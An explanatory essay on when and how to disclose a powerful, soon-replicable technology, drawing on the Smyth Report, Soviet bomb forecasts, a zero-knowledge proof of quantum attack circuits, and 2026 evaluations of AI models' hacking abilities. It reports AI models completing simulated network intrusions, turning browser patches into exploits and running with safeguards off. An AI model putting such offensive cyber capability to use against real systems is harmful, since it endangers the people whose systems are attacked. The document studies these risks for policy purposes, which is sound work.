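# How and when to disclose a powerful technology that others will soon be able to reproduce

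## The decision facing whoever has the technology first

A person, company or state that gains a powerful capability before anyone else (the "holder") has to decide how much to reveal, to whom and when. The capability may be a weapon, a laboratory method, a piece of software or an AI model. Disclosure means giving others knowledge of the capability or access to it, from stating that it exists to publishing it in full. Holders faced this decision in 1945 with the atomic bomb, in 2011 and 2012 with two papers on making a bird flu virus spread between mammals, and in 2019 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. AI companies now face it with each new generation of models.

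The technology can do great harm and great good. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair the software and the people who break into it. Because rivals are working toward the same thing, the holder can delay its spread but probably cannot prevent it. The holder can disclose more later but cannot take back what is already public, which seems to favour waiting. But if defenders are not warned, they lose time they could have spent preparing, and a later announcement cannot restore it.

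People who handle software flaws have faced a small version of this choice for decades. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), reduces the choice to two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw should keep asking: what should I do about it, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" According to the guide, if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too, and no single answer fits every case. For AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls the wider difficulty "the proliferation problem", meaning that the most capable models can spread rapidly.

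### The main options

- Secrecy: the holder tells nobody outside. It may still use the capability itself.
- Announcing without releasing: the holder states that the capability exists, perhaps with evidence, but gives nobody the means to use it. Defenders and governments get a warning, and rivals learn that the thing is possible.
- Access for chosen users: selected people may use the capability on the holder's terms, as in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, to companies and organisations that maintain critical software. If the chosen users are defenders and likely attackers have nothing comparable, the defenders have a head start.
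- Staged release: the holder gives access in steps, to more people or in stronger versions over time, and looks for trouble at each step.
- Full publication: anyone can obtain the capability and use it without asking.

A holder can combine these options, and often moves down the list as time passes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models one combination, in which selected defenders get an AI model at once and the public gets it on a set date. It compares this with lasting controlled access and with two kinds of immediate public release, one with built-in safeguards and one with almost none. Each of the four was best for society under some assumptions. Lasting controlled access was best when casual misuse was severe and skilled adversaries were slow to find another route to a capability good enough for the same purpose. Because the inputs are illustrative, a real holder cannot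 use the result to decide what to do, but it is evidence against any rule that one option is always right.

### AI models and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do. It sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute, and the boundary moves as the technology improves. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier within months and still be just as dangerous as before.

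Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has them can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and users send in requests. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, sets out the consequences. The developer of a hosted model can monitor use, improve safeguards when someone finds a way round them, ban users and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights permanently ends this control, since users can remove the safeguards and pass copies to machines that nobody monitors. Open weights also have advantages. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it staying the same, and some safety research requires access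 to the weights.

Researchers often place these arrangements on a scale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes one version to Solaiman, which runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to fully open. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer retains some control over the model only until its weights become downloadable. A holder can stage a release without reaching that point. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends first giving a few selected users access to a hosted model, because the developer can then update the model or shut it down with little disruption, and a flaw that surfaces early does less harm.

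Many of the abilities that worry people in 2026 concern software security. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it, and a patch is a software change that corrects it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* why patching can be slow. The maker may need days, weeks or months to produce a patch, and the organisations that use the software may then have to test it or wait for a scheduled shutdown. Old products may never get a patch. Meanwhile, the risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because more attackers start writing exploits for it.

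An attacker can study a patch to work out what flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Three periods to compare

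Much of the decision comes down to how three lengths of time compare.

Replication lag is the time between the holder getting the capability and others getting an adequate substitute. It differs between rivals, because a state agency that can steal the weights may need far less time than a criminal gang waiting for a public release. It also depends on the purpose. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding vulnerabilities but useless for carrying out a whole intrusion alone. The lag is short for cyber abilities. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best hosted models from four to seven months earlier.

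Preparation time is how long defenders need to protect whatever the capability threatens. In software this means finding flaws, writing patches and installing them; against a new pathogen it might mean producing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years". Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for such work the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can see a dangerous capability at the frontier and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Toner argues that the buffer does end, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of AI performance falls steeply once someone has reached it.

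Agreement time is how long governments need to settle on a limit and begin to enforce it. The United States Congress gives some idea of the pace. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the chance to act before the November elections essentially gone. Some of the delay has a purpose, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that policymakers who act too early risk measures that fail or do harm.

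Suppose replication lag is 12 months, preparation time is 9 months and agreement time is 18 months. Defenders and governments start work when the holder tells them. Times in the table are in months from the day the holder first has the capability.

| What the holder or others do | Others have the capability | Defenders are ready | Governments enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder tells defenders and governments at once, and nobody else | 12 | 9 | 18 |
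| Holder tells nobody for 4 months, then tells both | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| Holder publishes everything at once | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| As in the top row, and replication lag grows to 18 months | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| As in the top row, and agreement time falls to 12 months | 12 | 9 | 12 |

If the holder gives warning on the first day, defenders finish with three months to spare. If the holder waits four months to give warning, defenders finish one month late. Publishing the technology immediately leaves them exposed for nine months.

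The law comes too late in all three cases. Even with the earliest possible warning, governments begin to enforce their limit six months after others have the capability. A late limit can still bind companies that host their models, but officials in month 18 cannot collect the copies of open weights that a rival released in month 13. Closing the gap requires lengthening replication lag by six months, shortening agreement time by six, or changing each by three so that both are 15 months. Tighter security against theft might close some of the gap by lengthening the lag, and laws drafted in advance might close some by shortening agreement time. Forecasting might also help. If governments had seen the capability coming and started six months before the holder had it, an 18-month process would end in month 12. Toner recommends both slowing the spread and forecasting better to lengthen the adaptation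 buffer.

Disclosure can also speed up rivals. If learning that the capability exists makes them work harder and cuts the replication lag from 12 months to 10, the defenders' margin shrinks from three months to one. If the lag falls to 8 months, defenders finish a month late. The holder therefore has to weigh how much sooner each disclosure would get defenders and governments working against how much sooner rivals would have the capability.

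Nobody knows these periods exactly. Commey treats the time to a substitute and the time to deploy a defence as random, each with a constant chance of ending at any moment. If they average 12 and 9 months, and there is no public release in the meantime, the chance that defenders finish first is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57 percent. For a government limit that takes 18 months on average, the chance is 12/(12 + 18), or 40 percent. An average lead of three months therefore gives defenders only slightly better than even odds, and a limit that is six months too late on average still has a fair chance of arriving in time. The assumption of a constant chance spreads the outcomes very widely, so a holder with good information about its rivals could be more confident than this.

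### Two neighbouring questions

Deciding whether to build a capability is different from deciding how and when to disclose it, though the same people often face both decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company had also urged federal pauses in AI training. Such a pause affects whether and when a capability comes to exist, while disclosure concerns a capability that already exists and could be stolen even if its holder never released anything. Restraint, a deliberate limit on developing, using or spreading a capability, can apply to either decision. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarised an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. According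 to Parekh, the debate inside the companies covers both questions, ranging from keeping future models for the company's own use to whether to train new ones at all.

The other question is whether to publish something that nobody else is close to finding. Silence can then keep the capability out of the world, perhaps for decades, and defenders and governments may have all the time they need. Publication therefore makes a large difference to what would otherwise happen. Commey's model gives rough estimates. If the holder doesn't publish, an adversary that would need five years on average to obtain a substitute has an 82 percent chance of still lacking one a year from now, compared with 14 percent for an adversary that would need six months on average. A holder who wrongly believes that rivals are close behind may therefore publish when doing so helps them most.

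## What can be disclosed: that it is possible, how it works, or the thing itself

A holder that decides to disclose something must also choose how much to disclose, from stating only that the capability exists to handing over a copy. The table lists six levels, roughly in order of how much the holder gives up.

| Level | What the holder gives out | What it saves an imitator | What it gives defenders and legislators |
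|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A statement that the capability exists | Doubt about whether the goal is reachable | A reason to start preparing, if they believe the holder |
| Proof | Evidence that the statement is true | The worry that the holder is bluffing or mistaken | Grounds for spending money or passing a law |
| General approach | The main idea, such as which of several routes worked | Time and money on routes that fail | A better idea of what is at risk and which materials or tools to control |
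| Full method | Instructions complete enough to follow | Most of the research | Enough detail to design and test a specific defence |
| Limited use | Use on the holder's terms, with no method and no copy | For the user, the need to build anything while access lasts | Practical help, such as a list of flaws to repair |
| A copy | The thing itself | Nearly everything | Use and inspection that the holder cannot cut off |

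The order is only rough, because knowing a method and having a working capability don't always go together. Somebody with complete instructions for an atomic bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, and somebody with the full recipe for training an AI model still needs the computers. For a software exploit, knowing the method is practically the same as having the exploit. Open weights give people an AI model's capability without the recipe for training it.

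Defenders and legislators usually need different levels of detail. The maintainers of a browser cannot repair a flaw until they know where it is. A legislator deciding whether to require tighter security at AI companies needs credible evidence that a capability exists and a rough idea of when others will have it, but not the method. A holder can therefore give the details to a few people and warn many more, though even the warning can help rivals.

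### Why the bare fact helps rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when it could do harm or help somebody to do harm. Four of his types matter here:

- Data hazard: specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
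- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk, "even without a data-rich detailed specification".
- Attention hazard: drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data raises the risk, even if they are already "known".
- Signaling hazard: words or actions create a risk by revealing "some hidden quality of the sender".

Bostrom classes a full method as a data hazard and the general approach as an idea hazard. He adds that even demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A public warning can be an attention hazard because it narrows an adversary's search among countless ways of doing harm. Bostrom catalogues these risks but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

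A made-up example shows how much it can matter to disclose only that a capability is possible. A rival sees five possible routes to the capability, of which at most one works. Each takes six months and costs $20 million to try, and success is worth $150 million. The rival puts the chance that any of them works at 30 percent, or 6 percent per route. Trying the first route is then worth $9 million on average, less than half its cost. Each failure would slightly raise the odds of the remaining routes, but even after four failures, trying the fifth would be worth only about $12 million, so the rival never starts.

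Now the holder announces that it has the capability, and the rival becomes certain that one of the five routes works. Trying them one at a time takes three attempts on average, or 18 months and $60 million, so the project is worth doing. The rival could also try all five at once, which costs $100 million but takes only six months. A rival that had no plans to build the capability may therefore have it in half a year, even though the holder has revealed nothing about how it works.

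If the holder also reveals which route worked, the cost drops to $20 million. A rich rival saves money but no further time, since it could have tried every route at once. A rival that can afford only one route at a time also saves a year on average.

Announcing that a technology is possible matters much less if rivals already believed it was within reach. Secrecy can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

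### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible, so the United States government could only decide what else to disclose. On 12 August it released the Smyth Report, which the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written for General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. In the table's terms, it disclosed the general approach. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb used.

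The foreword to Groves and Smyth (1945) gives the official reasoning. Military security ruled out telling the whole story, but Groves saw no reason to keep the project's administrative history and the basic science from the public. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2017) that from 1944 the project's leaders worried about what they called the "Interim", the period between the use of the bomb and the arrival of domestic and international rules for it. They debated the report's release at the highest level, and President Truman personally approved it.

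The Smyth Report was also a way of keeping secrets. Von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, stresses that it marked the boundary between what people could and could not say. Groves wrote that it contained all the relevant science that security allowed, and he warned people against disclosing or obtaining more. Scientists who had worked on the bomb could then talk about anything in the report without guessing what was safe.

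Capable readers could get past that boundary. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had worked on radar and sonar during the war, but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report. Within about a year, they had written a book-length manuscript that touched on implosion, one of the project's most sensitive secrets. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group was persuaded to drop its discussion of implosion.

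Soviet readers were just as careful. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein quotes Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the Russian edition and concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had gone through the report "in great detail". Kramish was particularly concerned about a remark that by-products of fission had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working. A later American edition had omitted the remark, but Kramish judged that the Soviets certainly had the information. Wellerstein comments that people pay more attention to information when they notice an attempt to keep it secret.

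We can't tell from this how much time the report saved the Soviet project, which also had spies. Documents that Russian intelligence released in 1992 contain an extraordinary amount of detail about the bomb, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998). The report was probably more useful to the Soviet Union as an official check on stolen material than as a source of new ideas. A country without spies would have learned far more from it.

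### Checking a claim about something withheld

Hiroshima proved to everyone that the atomic bomb worked. A company that announces a dangerous AI model but keeps it private is harder to believe, especially since the announcement also advertises its product. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, but the public could not try the model. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of security tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

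Anthropic gave AISI access, so the institute could run its own tests. One of them, Cooling Tower, is a simulated network on which a model has to find and carry out an entire attack by itself. The version of Mythos Preview that went to selected companies in April succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The review also found two reasons why people had disagreed: some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored close to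 the maximum.

The evidence was weaker for Anthropic's other claim, that the model was much better at finding flaws. Companies with access reported a surge in flaws found, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and the extra searching may explain part of the surge. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

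The review was a useful check, but it was not fully independent. Some of the results came from Anthropic or from companies it had given access to, and Epoch AI could not confirm the details of one company's benchmark. The review also came two months after the announcement. AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind, so defenders who waited for the review before acting would have lost much of their head start.

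### Proving a claim without revealing the method

For some claims, a zero-knowledge proof offers a faster check. It convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time. If they repeat the test 20 times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The colour-blind person ends up practically certain that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

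Google used a proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web connections and cryptocurrencies. No existing machine is large enough to carry out the attack. They disclosed that it would need at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (a basic operation), or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations. The proof lets anyone confirm that Google has circuits of this size without seeing them.

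Google had previously published such work in full. The researchers said they changed this because of a growing risk that adversaries would turn "detailed cryptanalytic blueprints" into weapons, as quoted in *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* by Succinct, whose software produced the proof. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says Google also tried to limit panic by explaining which parts of blockchains such attacks cannot affect.

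Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, wrote that a proof is arguably stronger than ordinary peer review for this type of claim. Symbolic Software (2026) called the approach reasonable in principle for a problem with no good precedent. But the proof covers only the circuits. Google also estimated that an attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, and that estimate depends on hardware assumptions that no proof about a circuit can verify.

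The software that makes and checks a proof can also contain mistakes. About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had an even better attack, although it had no such attack. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company's engineers had exploited bugs in Google's code. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood.

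The secret lasted about two months. By 2 June, other researchers had reproduced and improved the circuits, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Google's figures may have helped them, because the proof convinced rivals as well as defenders that circuits of that size were achievable.

This technique suits claims that a program can check, such as the size of a circuit or whether an exploit works. It is much less useful for a broad claim that a model is better than expert security researchers, because judging that claim depends on choosing fair tests and comparisons.

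### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, and at first Anthropic could publish them. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. CyberScoop reported that the company had not yet worked out what people should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography that protects critical infrastructure.

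On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken common encryption, Anthropic published four more papers. One described a new way for a quantum computer to attack two post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers could see from the papers that the attack posed no practical threat. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

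A separate set of findings remained secret. On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods and suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of an older method, as a stopgap.

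The next day the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster, again without naming a weakened algorithm. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and offered no proof. They could have used a zero-knowledge proof to hide the method, but they would normally have had to name the weak algorithm.

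Outsiders soon inferred from the NSA's advice what the weakness probably was. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency no longer trusted some elliptic curves but still accepted others, along with RSA. He inferred that an AI system had found an attack roughly good enough to threaten the weaker curves and had probably made no progress against RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reached a similar conclusion and suspected an attack that needs no quantum computer. On 8 December, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness did concern elliptic curves.

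There was a good case for saying little, because organisations could adopt the first post-quantum standards, which NIST had released in 2024, without knowing what was wrong with the old methods. But the lack of detail left them guessing how urgent the work was and where to start. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom officials or companies had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian worried that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that would cost more and knock important systems offline.

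The reports also disagree about how the second company made its discovery. The joint statement says the two companies made their discoveries separately. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI already knew that Anthropic had found something, this would be a recent example of how quickly a capable rival can follow once it knows success is possible.

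## How soon others will have it, and how well this can be predicted

Estimating replication lag requires deciding which "others" count, which task their substitute must be good enough for, and which events mark the start and end of the lag. Each choice can change the estimate by months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag was therefore 64 days for people who wanted to run the model privately. It was 52 days for people willing to use the model on Moonshot's terms, because the company had released it on 23 October, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it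 cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), and it was shorter still for Moonshot's own staff, who had the model before its release.

How soon others will have a technology depends just as much on what counts as an adequate substitute. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten within a month of the Mythos announcement. The open-weight Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, succeeded in one of ten in July. If one success is enough, open-weight models were less than four months behind. But by then the best closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten, so anyone who needed that reliability still had no open-weight substitute.

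The starting date is harder to determine. Outsiders usually count from public release, but the holder has the capability before then, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for two months (an invented figure) before releasing it, the 64 days would become about four months. Limited releases add another possible date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October.

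A holder deciding when to warn defenders should count its lead from the day it has the capability, because it can start warning them then. Rivals also keep models private before releasing them. If a rival holds its model back for as long as the holder did, the gap between their public releases is about equal to the holder's lead. The gap understates the lead if the rival waits less time than the holder did, and overstates it if the rival waits longer.

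### Why several routes shorten the wait

The holder loses its lead as soon as any route succeeds. Suppose a rival might build the capability, a spy might steal it, and another company might publish something equivalent. Suppose also that each route would take two years on average, with a constant chance of success, as in Commey's model. Each route then has a rate of 1/24 per month. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to 1/8 per month, and the first success comes after eight months on average. The chance that nobody has succeeded after a year is about 22 percent, compared with 61 percent for a single route.

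This also shows how much it helps to close a route. Better security that ruled out theft would lengthen the average wait from 8 months to 12. Suppose instead that theft would take 6 months on average and the other two routes 2 years each. The average wait would then be 4 months, and ruling out theft would lengthen it to 12. Ruling out one of the slower routes would add less than a month.

The eight-month estimate assumes that each route's chance of success stays constant over time and that the routes are independent. A constant chance means that a rival could succeed in the first week, which is plausible for theft but not for building a factory. If each route instead takes between one and three years, with every date in that range equally likely, the average is still two years, but the first of three arrives after 18 months on average. Routes may also depend on each other. Three rivals who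 are all waiting for the same scarce chips will tend to finish together, so having three of them shortens the wait very little.

### Predicting the Soviet bomb

American officials had to estimate how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb before the United States had used one. General Groves estimated about twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime scientific research, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any nation with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In June 1945 the Franck Report, by a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, also estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, but eight or ten to catch up if the United States kept working.

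The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

Groves based his forecast partly on his belief that the Soviet Union had almost no usable uranium, while the United States and Britain were buying up the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. He also doubted that Soviet industry could build plants as large and precise as the American ones. The scientists focused on what Soviet physicists already knew. The discovery of fission had been public since 1939, and the Franck Report argued that these physicists had understood its implications by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide them.

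Not everyone with industrial experience reached the same answer as Groves. Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, told a government committee in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant.

Groves was most clearly wrong about uranium. Soviet forces found uranium stocks in Germany, mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more, and the Soviet Union learned to use its own low-grade ore. Groves had to assume that a bottleneck would hold back a determined state for two decades, while the scientists only had to assume that the state would find one way around it.

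The scientists also had some luck, because most of them didn't know about the Soviet spies inside the project. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without it, the lag would have been five or six years, longer than Bush and Conant expected but still much less than twenty. The spies, the captured uranium and the Soviet physicists' own work each made the others more useful, so they can't be treated as separate routes whose rates simply add.

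Later estimates were not much better. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the earliest the Soviet Union might have a bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. A CIA report dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, repeated those dates.

### Measuring the gap between open and closed AI models

Unlike Groves, AI forecasters can look at many past lags. Open-weight models are a useful case because anyone can test them and their release dates are public.

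In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall on a network because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

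*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used the same cybersecurity index as Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview.

| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
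| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models on general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, at the release of the weights on 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on general ability | 64 days |
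| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | The same models and index | 93 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap, however, is slightly longer than the average of about three months that Epoch AI reported for general ability in October 2025.

The figures differ partly because they cover different tasks. Open models lagged less on general ability than on cybersecurity, and they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the nonprofit SaferAI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks.

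The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Raschka's two figures describe the same model, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared. A new release can shrink it at once. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and Mantell and Stewart count back from October to get a gap of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 had already been out for at least two weeks by then, so counting from its release would give a somewhat smaller gap.

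Different indexes can show different trends. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plotted the lag with Epoch AI's index, and the curve was noticeably different from an earlier plot based on Artificial Analysis, where the gap seemed to collapse at the end. The lag also changes if the "others" are a country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

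A holder should therefore choose the measurement that matches the threat. If the threat is a criminal who wants unmonitored help breaking into networks, the cyber figures are more relevant than Raschka's, and the date weights become public matters more than the date a rival company first has a similar model.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights became public. It did much worse on cybersecurity. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models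 achieved the most serious result, running code of their choosing on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified solutions to the evaluation's hardest set of challenges.

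The evaluators switched off safeguards that stay on in the public versions of the American models, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For an outsider looking for a model that would help with an attack, the gap in usable ability was therefore smaller than these results show.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months later. This model did much better, even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same tools and that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off.

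Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed.

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and with two in ten, from about 3 to 56 percent (95 percent confidence intervals). The true difference between the models may also be larger than the observed one. As in AISI's earlier tests, no human defenders were trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

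Even so, the timing fits the earlier trend. In July AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. But adding the earlier lag of four to seven months to the June release of Mythos 5 gives a date between October and January, and an open equivalent arrived in November.

### Anthropic's forecast

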